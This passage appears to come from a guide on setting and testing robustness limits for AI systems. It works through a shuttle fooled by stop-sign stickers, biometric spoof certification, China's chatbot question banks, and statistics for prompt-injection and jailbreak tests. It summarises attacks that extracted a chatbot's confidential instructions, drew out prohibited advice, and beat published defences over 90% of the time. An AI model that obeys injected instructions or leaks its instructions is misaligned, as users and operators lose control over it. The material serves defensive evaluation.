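FIDO and Android both test deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems, but nearly all the fakes are copies of a real person. An adversarial sticker is different because the attacker computes a pattern to exploit the network, and that pattern doesn't need to look like anything. Android says its face test mainly covers copies and doesn't address attacks with LEDs or patterns that work like a master key. Android considers it plausible that researchers will make such attacks work, and plans to revise the test if they do. The published limit therefore doesn't cover the attack most like the shuttle's sticker.

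Attackers can also bypass the camera and feed a fake video straight into the software, which is called an injection attack. The FIDO Alliance only requires the vendor to document its protections against these attacks and the laboratory to check the documentation. In Europe, laboratories test injection attacks under a separate specification, CEN TS 18099, according to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*. The certification behind a claim such as "certified to 7%" therefore doesn't measure how often injected deepfakes get through.

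### China's question banks

China has published pass rates for a much broader kind of system. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) for chatbots and other generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. These include discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and incitement to overthrow the socialist system, so the rate partly measures compliance with China's political content rules.

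An appendix describes how to build the test. The question bank should contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14, and the assessor should update it at least once a month. Two further banks contain at least 500 questions each, one of questions the service should refuse and one of questions it should answer. According to the consulting site Tech Jack Solutions, testers draw 300 questions from each of these two banks. The service has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer, so it can make up to 15 mistakes on each set. Anyone relying on these two percentages should check them in the standard itself.

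None of these rates is a limit on adversarial attacks. The instructions for the main bank cover its size and topics, but don't ask for questions reworded to get past the service's safeguards. In a separate clause, the Standardization Administration of China requires providers to monitor inputs for injection and adversarial attacks but sets no success rate. A service could give safe answers to 95% of plainly worded questions and still fail against most jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat safeguards.

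The 90% rate is also an average over all the risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, 50 questions on one risk are 2.5% of the total. If the sample has the same proportions, a service could fail every question on four such risks and still score 90%. A separate limit for each risk, like FIDO's limit for each type of fake, would prevent this.

| Scheme | What it counts | Limit | Adversarial inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
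| FIDO, lower levels | Accepted fakes of each type | 15% | Yes, mostly physical copies |
| FIDO, higher levels | Accepted fakes of each type | 7% | Yes, mostly physical copies |
| FIDO, remote face check | Accepted fakes of each type, and overall | 7% and 4% | Yes, mostly physical copies |
| Android Class 3 | Accepted fakes overall | 7% | Yes, mostly physical copies |
| China, generated content | Outputs free of 31 risks | At least 90% | Not required |
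| China, harmful questions | Correct refusals | At least 95% | Not required |
| China, legitimate questions | Wrong refusals | At most 5% | No |

### What made these numbers possible

A biometric reader has one task, to let the right person in and keep everyone else out, so the attacks on it can be listed. FIDO's secretariat approves the recipes for fakes and checks that different laboratories use comparable ones, which partly addresses ISO/IEC's concern about reproducing results. Laboratories also check every fake before using it, for example by confirming that it fools a reader with no spoof detection, because a badly made fake would make the product look secure.

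The laboratories are independent of the vendors, and FIDO accredits them. Android devices need third-party testing too, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats*.

Each scheme also has an owner who can change the limit. A January 2018 draft of FIDO's requirements allowed most types of fake to succeed up to 20% of the time and any type up to 50%. The FIDO Alliance changed the limit to 7% in 2020, added the 15% level in 2021 and added deepfake videos to the test in 2023. It made these changes without having to find one limit for every AI system.

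However, a vendor can train its product on the particular fakes in a fixed list of attacks, because FIDO's laboratories have to give vendors the recipes well before the test. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, concluded that spoof detection is "still not a solved problem", despite years of competitions and certification.

China's scheme is less like the biometric ones. The standard sets the size of the question bank but not the questions, so two services with the same score may have faced tests of very different difficulty.

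The shuttle also has one narrow task, and the vehicle approval authority could be responsible for the limit. But there is no approved list of stickers and no laboratory accredited to test them. Even if there were, FIDO's 7% would be too high to copy, because it is 14 times the 0.5% derived for the junction. FIDO's method is more useful to the shuttle's provider, which could set a separate limit for each family of stickers and count a sticker in the test only if it fools an undefended detector.

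### No worse than what came before

A provider can also set a limit by comparing the product with the system it replaces, with people, or with the best published results. This avoids deciding how much harm is tolerable in absolute terms, but the limit depends heavily on what the provider compares.

Suppose human drivers run one stop sign in 1,000, with or without a sticker, since they can still read the sign. The shuttle runs one clean sign in 10,000 but one stickered sign in 20. (These figures are invented.) If *a* is the share of approaches with a sticker, the shuttle's overall rate is

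$$(1 - a) \times 0.0001 + a \times 0.05$$

When one approach in 1,000 has a sticker, the shuttle's overall rate is 0.015%, far better than the drivers' 0.1%. When one in 50 does, it is 0.11%, slightly worse than the drivers'. Whoever puts up the stickers therefore determines whether the shuttle is safer overall than a human driver. At stickered signs, the shuttle's rate is 50 times the drivers' in both cases. An acceptance criterion for attacks should compare the two at those signs as well as over all traffic.

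If the shuttle replaces a bus with a driver, "no worse than the old system" leads to the same comparison. If it replaces an older driverless shuttle, the baseline may be much easier to beat, and it may be unknown if nobody tested the old shuttle with stickers. A new system can also introduce a weakness its predecessor couldn't have. For example, an older shuttle that stopped only at signs on its map would miss temporary signs, but stickers wouldn't affect where it stopped.

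The published state of the art is easier to look up, but it may be low. The best defended ImageNet model has a robust accuracy of about 62%, so a provider that promised only to match it could keep that promise with a classifier that gets more than a third of attacked images wrong.

### Paul and Nandy's rule

Paul and Nandy combine two kinds of baseline in one rule, which they wrote to turn the AI Act's "appropriate level" of robustness into a number. The pass rate is the share of attacks that the system withstands:

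$$\text{required pass rate} = \max(\text{floor},\ \text{claimed baseline} - \text{permitted loss})$$

The floor comes from the state of the art, such as a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once there is one. The claimed baseline is the robustness that the provider states in its technical documentation. The permitted loss is how far the system may fall below that claim. With a floor of 90%, a baseline of 97% and a permitted loss of 3 percentage points,

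$$\max(90\%,\ 97\% - 3\%) = 94\%$$

If the provider had claimed only 92%, the second term would be 89% and the floor of 90% would apply.

In the mildest scenario for the shuttle, at most 5% of attacks could succeed, so the required pass rate was 95%. A shuttle that withstands 94% of attacks would satisfy Paul and Nandy's rule but cause 20% more harm than the provider had decided to tolerate. The 95% requirement has to take precedence, because performing as well as promised doesn't make the extra harm acceptable. Under the 0.5% limit, the required pass rate would be 99.5%, and a shuttle that met the rule with 94% would let through 12 times as many attacks as the limit allows.

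Sometimes the baseline is stricter. If the provider claims 99% and permits a loss of 1 point, the rule requires 98%. A shuttle that then scores 96% is within the 95% limit, but it is doing worse than its provider said it would, and somebody should find out why before it carries passengers. The safest approach is to take the strictest of the three:

$$\text{required pass rate} = \max(\text{risk-derived rate},\ \text{floor},\ \text{baseline} - \text{permitted loss})$$

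### A baseline that the provider declares

The rule is weak because the provider supplies most of its inputs. A provider that measures 97% but claims 93% lowers its required pass rate from 94% to 90%. It could also reach 90% by claiming 97% and permitting a loss of 7 points. A provider that reports its best result honestly therefore faces the hardest test. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 has a similar problem because it lets developers base a threshold on their own early results.

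The baseline can also fall from one version to the next. Suppose the shuttle's first version scores 97% and the second passes with 94%. If the provider then updates the baseline in its documentation to 94%, the third version needs only 91% to pass. If it scores 91%, the share of successful attacks will have tripled from 3% to 9%, even though every version passed. Keeping the original baseline until an assessor agrees to change it would prevent this.

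Paul and Nandy don't claim to remove the subjectivity. Their software records the floor, the baseline and the permitted loss, along with their sources, so that an assessor can challenge them. This is better than an unexplained 94%, but it helps only if the assessor has an independent measurement to compare with the claim. An independent tester should measure the baseline, using the same attacks as the acceptance test.

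The floor is harder for a provider to manipulate, but the provider may still be able to choose among benchmarks. A score from a benchmark with weak attacks isn't comparable with a pass rate under strong ones. The floor also falls when attacks improve. If a new kind of sticker cuts the best detector's pass rate from 95% to 70%, an updated floor falls to 70% too, although the junction is as dangerous as before. A shuttle that matches its competitors can therefore meet the floor and still be unsafe.

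### The two case studies

Paul and Nandy tried their framework on two systems, one of which was a chatbot that gave regulated financial advice and answered 12,000 questions a day. Nobody had tested the chatbot against attacks, so Paul and Nandy ran 200, including hidden instructions and jailbreaks. The attacks extracted its confidential instructions 23% of the time and got it to give prohibited advice 8% of the time.

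Paul and Nandy say that both rates failed the threshold, but they don't give the floor, baseline or permitted loss behind it. If an 8% attack success rate means a 92% pass rate, the threshold must have been above 92%. The chatbot would fail on prohibited advice at the 94% threshold in the example above but pass at 90%, so the result depends on the missing numbers. It is also unclear what baseline the provider could have claimed for attacks it had never tested.

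The other system wrote 3,500 pieces of marketing text a day. Its safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful outputs but let through 34% of claims that were technically true but misleading. Paul and Nandy list this as a robustness problem under Article 15 but don't report a threshold for it. They also class the system as limited-risk, and Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems.

The framework found all twelve problems that a manual audit had found in the two systems, and for the chatbot it took 18 hours instead of 72. This is useful evidence that software can do much of the checking, but not that the rule produces good thresholds. Both systems had serious problems, so the studies can't show whether a system that passes is safe, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their thresholds currently rest on expert judgement.

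The chatbot study shows a case where a baseline works well. The operator rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week, and over six weeks its rate of made-up answers to a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The framework flagged the first rebuild by detecting that the documents had changed. A baseline rule that permitted a loss of 3 percentage points (an invented figure) would also have caught the decline, because the share of answers that were not made up fell from 96.8% to 92.9%, below the required 93.8%.

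The shuttle's provider could use a baseline in the same way for software updates. An independent tester would test the old and new versions against the same stickers, and the provider would hold back the update if the new version did worse by more than the permitted loss. The old version's score is a fair baseline because the tester has just measured it under the same attacks. The new version would still have to meet the 0.5% limit, and the tester would also need to try new stickers, since an update can protect the shuttle against the known ones but leave it vulnerable to others.

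## Testing whether a system meets the limit

Suppose a tester puts stickers on signs along the shuttle's route and makes 600 approaches, and the shuttle detects the sign in time on every one. The true attack success rate could still be 0.4%, because at that rate the attack would have about a 9% chance of failing all 600 times. The tester can calculate how large this sampling error might be.

The result also depends on which stickers the tester used. A more skilled attacker might design one that works on half of all approaches, and the 600 results can't be used to estimate how likely that is. Apart from sampling error, a measured attack success rate is therefore only a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could achieve.

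A stronger attack than the tester's can lower a system's score by much more than the sampling error. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for an AI agent that looks at images of web-shop pages. One defence compressed each image as a JPEG. Against an attacker who didn't know about the compression, the agent got 40.0% of 60 pages right, with a confidence interval from 28.3% to 51.7%. Against an attacker who took the compression into account, it got 8.3% right, 20 points below the bottom of that interval. The interval covered only the sampling error from choosing 60 pages and didn't account for a stronger attack.

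### How many approaches the test needs

If an attack succeeds on a share *s* of approaches, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent approaches is (1 − *s*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, a tester needs enough approaches to make that chance at most 5% for a shuttle exactly at the limit:

$$(1 - s)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - s)}$$

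For small limits this is roughly 3/*s*. If the plan allows one success, the chance of exactly one has to be added:

$$(1 - s)^n + n s (1 - s)^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

The table applies both formulas to the three limits derived earlier from the shuttle's tolerable risk.

| Limit | Approaches if no success is allowed | Approaches if one success is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
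| 0.05% | 5,990 | 9,486 |

At five minutes per approach, 598 approaches take about 50 hours and 5,990 take about 500.

Allowing no successes gives the shortest test, but good systems can fail it by chance. A shuttle with a true rate of 0.05%, a tenth of the 0.5% limit, would pass the 598-approach test only 74% of the time. With 947 approaches and one success allowed, it would pass 92% of the time. A shuttle exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing either test, so the longer test makes a good shuttle less likely to fail without making the limit easier to meet.

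The same reasoning applies when more attacks succeed. In the earlier example, the sticker worked on 12 of 400 approaches, a measured rate of 3%. A tester could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 4.8%, so the shuttle would just pass a 5% limit.

### Approaches that aren't independent

These numbers assume that each approach is a separate draw. Twenty approaches to one sign on one afternoon share the same sticker and much the same light. If the shuttle detects the sign on the first approach, it will probably do so on the other 19, so they add little evidence. A standard correction estimates how many independent approaches a grouped test is worth:

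$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of approaches in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, 600 approaches in 30 groups of 20 are equivalent to about 57 independent ones, slightly too few to test even the 5% limit. The same 600 approaches in 300 groups of two are equivalent to 400 independent ones.

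Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a safety report) for its language model Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which successful attacks were strongly grouped. An automated attacker made 200 attempts to inject malicious instructions in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer. With the model's extended reasoning on and additional safeguards off, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. If the attempts were independent, a tester could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.8%. But every success came from a single scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. If the tester counts scenarios instead of attempts, the attacker succeeded in one of 14, and the 95% upper limit on the share of vulnerable scenarios is about 30%.

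Attempts that build on one another raise the same problem. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that correlated attempts make a confidence interval less reliable, and it counts an adaptive attack with several passes as one trial.

The shuttle's limit applies to the best sticker an attacker can find, but a thousand approaches with one design are evidence about that design only. The tester should therefore search for the strongest designs first and then give each its own 598 approaches, spread over different days, hours and signs. If the shuttle has to pass with every design, a shuttle at or above the limit with any one of them has at most about a 5% chance of passing, however many designs are tested.

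### Repeated attempts

By the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, an attack with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that this formula need not hold for adaptive attacks or for requests that differ in difficulty. Published results allow a comparison, with the figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5 taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the others from Anthropic's system card.

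| Prompt injection test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The formula always overestimates because it treats every case as average, when some are easy and others hard. Repetition quickly breaks the easy cases and barely affects the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially on any single problem, while results averaged over many problems improve much more slowly, as a power law. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the spread between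 cases with a beta distribution and uses it to estimate the risk from large numbers of attempts.

These methods help when a full test is too expensive, but running all the attempts is more reliable and catches failures that a single attempt misses. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model, without disguising them. In the baseline test, an AI judge found no harmful answers. When they sent each request 100 times, the judge found at least one harmful answer to half of them, although some of the model's answers were incoherent or off-topic.

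An acceptance criterion for an online service should therefore specify a number of attempts and limit the share of scenarios that an attacker can break within that number. The shuttle's limit already accounts for repeated attempts on the road, because λ includes every approach to a stickered sign. The tester should account for attempts made at home on a copy of the network when searching for the strongest sticker designs.

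### How published defences failed

Many published defences have failed against attacks designed specifically for them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an early case in which Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. Many defences also failed against stronger standard attacks. According to Talluri, when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they retested more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than before for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

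Defences that use randomness are especially easy to overrate. One method adds noise to an image, then uses a generative model to remove the noise, which tends to remove the attacker's changes too. Its developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they had only approximated some of the information an attacker would use, because calculating it exactly takes so much computing. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that two later evaluations found accuracies of 46.84% and 45.83%.

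The most thorough recent study of language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), found larger gaps. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using four approaches: calculating changes from the model's internals, training an attacking model by trial and error, an evolutionary search, and a public competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers chose the approach they thought most likely to work against each defence, and checked successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting flaws in the scoring. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

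Two of those defences help a model stick to the user's task, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request. A benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. A provider that had run only the fixed attacks could have passed a 5% limit. Tightening the limit to 2% as a safety margin wouldn't have helped, because the fixed attacks understated the risk by a factor of nearly 100.

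The 90% failure rate can't be generalised to every system, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested research defences. Claude Opus 5 did much better against attackers that refine their methods. In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, compared with 7.03% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. However, that attacker had trained on earlier models, so one trained on Claude Opus 5 itself might do better. In a separate browser test with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, professional testers' attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the calculation above would only show with 95% confidence that those attacks work in fewer than 2.3% of such scenarios.

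Willison (2026), a software developer, made the same point about a system that had withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. If those attempts had been independent, they would have been enough to show that the system met even a 0.05% limit. But as Willison wrote, 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach couldn't get through.

### What proofs and certificates add

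A proof that no alteration in a defined set changes the network's output covers every attack in that set, including attacks nobody has invented yet. No other kind of evidence rules out a better attack within that set, so a proof is worth having wherever the set matches a real threat.

Most proofs cover one photograph at a time, so some sampling error usually remains. If a tester proves stability for all of 598 randomly chosen photographs, they can be 95% confident that more than 99.5% of similar photographs are also stable. That would be much stronger evidence than 598 failed attacks, provided the set of alterations included realistic stickers.

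*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that randomised smoothing requires substantial computation and typically certifies only alterations smaller than those people fail to notice. The certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(*p*), is at present too small partly because the tester has to estimate *p* from a limited number of noisy copies. If σ is 0.25 and the network gives the same answer for every copy, 1,000 copies certify a radius of about 0.62 with 99.9% confidence. Using 100 times as many copies increases the radius by only about half, to 0.95. The sticker in the earlier example was at a distance of about 17.5, more than 18 times that radius.

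More noise would increase the radius, but the network would then have to recognise signs through that noise. Exact proofs avoid the sampling problem but require even more computing for large networks. SoundnessBench showed that software bugs have undermined some of these proofs.

The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes a similar trade-off, in which formal methods can give guarantees but sometimes cannot check every property, while statistical methods can explore the whole range of inputs but give no guarantees (ISO, 2025). For the shuttle, a proof could rule out small errors from camera noise or simplified arithmetic, but the evidence about stickers still has to come from attacks.

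### Failure rates too low to test

Safety engineers encountered the limits of testing long before researchers fooled image classifiers with stickers on road signs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that is allowed a probability of failure of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Software at that limit would fail about once every 10 billion hours on average. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers should expect to wait 114 years for a single failure.

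They also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug found and extrapolate the improvement. For one program in an earlier experiment, the trend would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The second is to run several separately written versions and use the majority output, which works well if the versions fail independently. Researchers had tested that assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

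*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why debugging yields diminishing returns. Testers first find the faults that show up most often, and the remaining ones take ever longer to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In one command and control system, raising the average time between failures by a factor of 3.6 took nearly 12 times as much total testing.

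An attacker who finds a fault that ordinary traffic rarely triggers can trigger it every day, so testing on ordinary traffic gives even less assurance against attacks than against accidents.

By the same arithmetic, testing alone cannot show that a system meets an hourly SIL target. The table uses the highest failure rate allowed in each band and assumes that each shuttle operates 4,000 hours a year.

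| SIL | Limit on dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free operation needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 75 shuttle-years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 750 shuttle-years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 7,500 shuttle-years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 75,000 shuttle-years |

A fleet of 100 shuttles could demonstrate SIL 1 in nine months, SIL 2 in seven and a half years and SIL 3 in 75 years, if the software didn't change during that time. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, while Part 7 acknowledges the difficulty of showing ultra-high reliability that way.

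Testers can check the shuttle's 0.5% limit because they put up the sticker themselves and don't have to wait for a vandal to do it. They couldn't directly test the underlying target of one harmful event in 100,000 years, because that would take about 300,000 shuttle-years without a harmful event.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that faster computers have eased the problem since 1993, because engineers can now simulate very long tests. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the rule for judging each result are trustworthy. A simulator might run 5,990 approaches overnight, but the result is only as good as the simulator's imitation of a printed sticker in low sun. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing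 budget. They see no agreement on what following a SIL's recommended practices shows about a system's actual reliability. A provider that can't test whether its system meets a target therefore can't assume that good development practice has achieved it.

### Running the test

The tester should fix the number of approaches and the permitted number of successes in advance. Suppose the plan is 598 approaches with no successes, but after one success the provider asks to continue to 947, where one success is allowed. Either plan alone would give a shuttle exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing, but switching between them raises that chance to about 7.6%. If the provider instead runs the 598-approach test ten times and reports only the best result, the chance rises to about 40%. The report should therefore list every test of the same version, including abandoned ones.

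The search for strong stickers needs a stopping rule, because a short search makes any system look robust. One option is a fixed budget, which makes results comparable. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attacker full knowledge of how each defence works and up to ten rounds to refine an attack, but a real attacker may not stop at ten. The shuttle's testers could instead stop when another month of searching produces no sticker that works better on the copy of the network. If the success rate is still rising when the money runs out, the report should say so, because the final figure is then clearly too low.

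Testers should then measure the chosen stickers on fresh approaches. If they try 200 designs ten times each and pick the best, some of its success will be luck, so its score from the search isn't a fair estimate.

The developers must not have seen the final stickers or trained the network on them. ISO recommends keeping the content of test data independent of the training data as far as is reasonably practical. Using different stickers for the test isn't enough if the same method produced both the training and test stickers. Nasr and colleagues broke three defences whose developers had trained the model on examples of attacks. The test should therefore include at least one attack method that the developers didn't use in training.

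An independent tester has less reason to stop early, but needs the same information as the attacker in the shuttle's threat model, who knows the network and its defences. This information can be shared under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. Testers should also show that they can attack well by first fooling an undefended detector, or one with a known weakness. If they can't, their failure to fool the shuttle is weak evidence that it is robust. This check also catches broken tools. Cinà and colleagues found attack software that crashed under certain conditions, and a careless tester could record a crash as a successful defence.

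A test's result depends as much on the rule for recognising a successful attack as on the attack itself. Nguyen and colleagues tested harmful requests translated into less common languages. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% as successes, while an AI judge that considered whether the answer was useful counted 2.7%. In many cases the model had only translated the request back into English. For the shuttle, the planning software's log can show whether the software received a stop sign in the braking window, and the tester should compare a sample of logs with video.

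Someone also has to check that each attack stays within the rules. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes a picture of a house that was altered within the usual budget, but that people also mistook for a road. The tester should measure each sticker and ask several people whether they still see a stop sign. Testing a plain grey sticker of the same size as a control shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the sign. *AutoAdvExBench* uses a similar control, an attack that leaves the images unchanged, and the defended models average 85.8% accuracy under it.

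### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. In Anthropic's browser test without additional safeguards, 0.93% of attack attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, 3.70% against Claude Opus 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5, all with extended reasoning on. Anthropic made all three models and tested them on the same 129 scenarios, but the result for one would have been a poor guide to another.

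Even a small fix can invalidate earlier test results. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the repair could make the software. If the shuttle's developers retrain the network after a failed test, they can't count the approaches it passed before the change.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network or changed defence | New search for stickers, then the full measurement |
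| New camera, or simplified arithmetic for a new chip | Saved stickers first, as a quick check, then a new search and the full measurement |
| Higher speed, or a change in how the shuttle remembers signs | New braking window or definition of success, then the full measurement |
| New published attack | A trial on a copy of the network, then the full measurement if the attack beats the earlier stickers |
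| A missed stickered sign in service | Investigation, then the full measurement after any fix |
| A year without any of these | New search for stickers |

The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires any scheduled re-evaluation to repeat the original verification and validation. If a network keeps learning in service, the organisation must test it on both the old and the new data. These rules cover changes to the network and its surroundings, so the provider itself has to add new attacks to the list.

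A new attack is the easiest trigger to miss, because nothing about the shuttle has changed. Somebody has to follow the research and have the authority to order a trial on the copy. If the attack works on the copy, the old result no longer supports the 0.5% claim. The full measurement may take weeks, and in the meantime the operator could put a driver on board or keep the shuttle off streets with temporary signs.

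## Writing and reviewing the assurance argument

The shuttle's provider now has a limit of 0.5%, a threat model and a test plan. It still has to convince the vehicle approval authority, in a written assurance argument, that a shuttle that passes the test is acceptable on this route. The argument must be written so that a reviewer can find its weak points.

### Claims that sound alike

Providers make three claims about robustness that are easy to confuse. A process claim is that the provider followed the standard. A test claim is that the system meets the declared threshold. A limit claim is that the threshold is strict enough for the risk to be acceptable.

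The developers who saw a 22% attack success rate in trials set their limit at 25% and then measured 23% in the formal test. Their process claim may be true, because they set a threshold before the test and wrote down their reasons. With enough test approaches, their test claim would also be true. But if the shuttle meets 20 attacked signs a year, their limit claim is false however much they test, because the risk formula derived earlier shows that a 25% success rate would cause 50 times as much harm as the provider had decided to tolerate.

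Conversely, a company that has never read the standard might build a shuttle that misses only one stickered sign in 10,000.

If a standard requires a threshold but doesn't give one, it directly supports only the process claim. If it also contains a good test method, it makes the test claim easier to believe. It can't support the limit claim, because the committee that wrote it knew nothing about this junction, its traffic or the people who put stickers on its signs. The provider has to argue for the limit claim separately.

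Standards for assurance arguments don't set a threshold either. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance — Assurance case* sets minimum requirements for an assurance case, the document that combines the claims, reasoning and evidence. A conforming case needs a top-level claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. The standard places no requirements on their quality, so a well-organised case for the 25% limit could conform even if its evidence was weak.

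### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to the project

Carmakers have a more specific document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. It extends the vehicle safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI but sets no numerical thresholds. ISO explains in the introduction that uses of AI in vehicles vary so much, and the technology changes so quickly, that it considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk. The document instead offers principles for a "project-specific assurance argument".

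Numerical targets therefore belong inside each project's argument. ISO covers "the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments" in its chapter on assurance arguments and the design of thresholds in its chapter on safety requirements. The shuttle shows why an assurance argument needs both numerical targets and qualitative arguments. A tester can check a target of 0.5% by counting, but the provider has to give reasons to believe that the stickers resemble those a real attacker would use and that 0.5% is strict enough, because counting can't establish either.

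*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists some of the binding requirements. Each test of an AI component must have pass-or-fail criteria. The provider must also justify its requirements for the AI system, for example by showing that they meet the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers assigned to it. The AI team doesn't have to justify the vehicle's own target, because ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to other vehicle standards.

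*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this arrangement. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers using ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 have already broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, they haven't done this for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves in some conditions but hand control back to a person when necessary.

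The gap is wider for attacks. Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 gives the AI team a limit for sticker attacks. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists recommended starting points for AI safety requirements: the functional requirements, the safety requirements assigned to the AI system, the range of inputs, desirable safety properties, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. The list doesn't explicitly include a threat model, so the shuttle's provider would have to account for attackers through one of these items. ISO abandoned a proposal for a second part on 16 March 2026, so providers shouldn't wait for one.

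### Where the numbers come from in BSI's stop-sign example

BSI published Hawkins's worked example in January 2025. It concerns a camera that detects stop signs, so it closely resembles the shuttle case except for the attacker.

Hawkins starts from the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers would derive this from an ISO 26262 analysis, then use the number of signs on the road to work out the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The example never gives either figure, although the later numbers should depend on them.

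It continues with requirements for the detector, which must find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. Hawkins then combines these requirements and a limit on false detections into one score, mean average precision. The score reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well it locates them. The detector must score at least 0.90 out of 1.

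| Number | Where it comes from | What a reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted misses per 1,000 miles | Vehicle safety analysis | The figure, and the tolerable harm behind it |
| 95% of frames within 80 metres | Frame rate, decision software and stopping distance | The calculation from missed signs to missed frames |
| 1.2 metres | Road layouts and the direction signs face | The layouts that make 1.2 safe and a larger error unsafe |
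| Score of 0.90 | A trade-off between the detector requirements | Proof that any detector scoring 0.90 meets each of them |
| Haze up to 0.5 | A test result for the chosen model | How 0.5 compares with fog on the road |

The step from signs to frames matters most. Suppose a vehicle passes 100 stop signs and films 100 frames of each, and the detector misses 5% of the 10,000 frames, which meets the 95% requirement. If it misses five frames of every sign, the vehicle will probably stop every time. But if it misses all 100 frames of five signs, the vehicle runs those five signs.

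The wording on false detections also needs revision. Where there is no sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that it must report no sign in more than 99% of frames, or that it must never report a nonexistent sign with more than 99% confidence. On the second reading, a detector could report one in every frame with 98% confidence and still pass.

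Hawkins acknowledges that the choice of 0.90 needs its own justification and describes how to start one by converting errors in the image into distances on the road. The example illustrates a single round of a process, so it can leave out the missing figures, but a real argument that copied it would need to include them.

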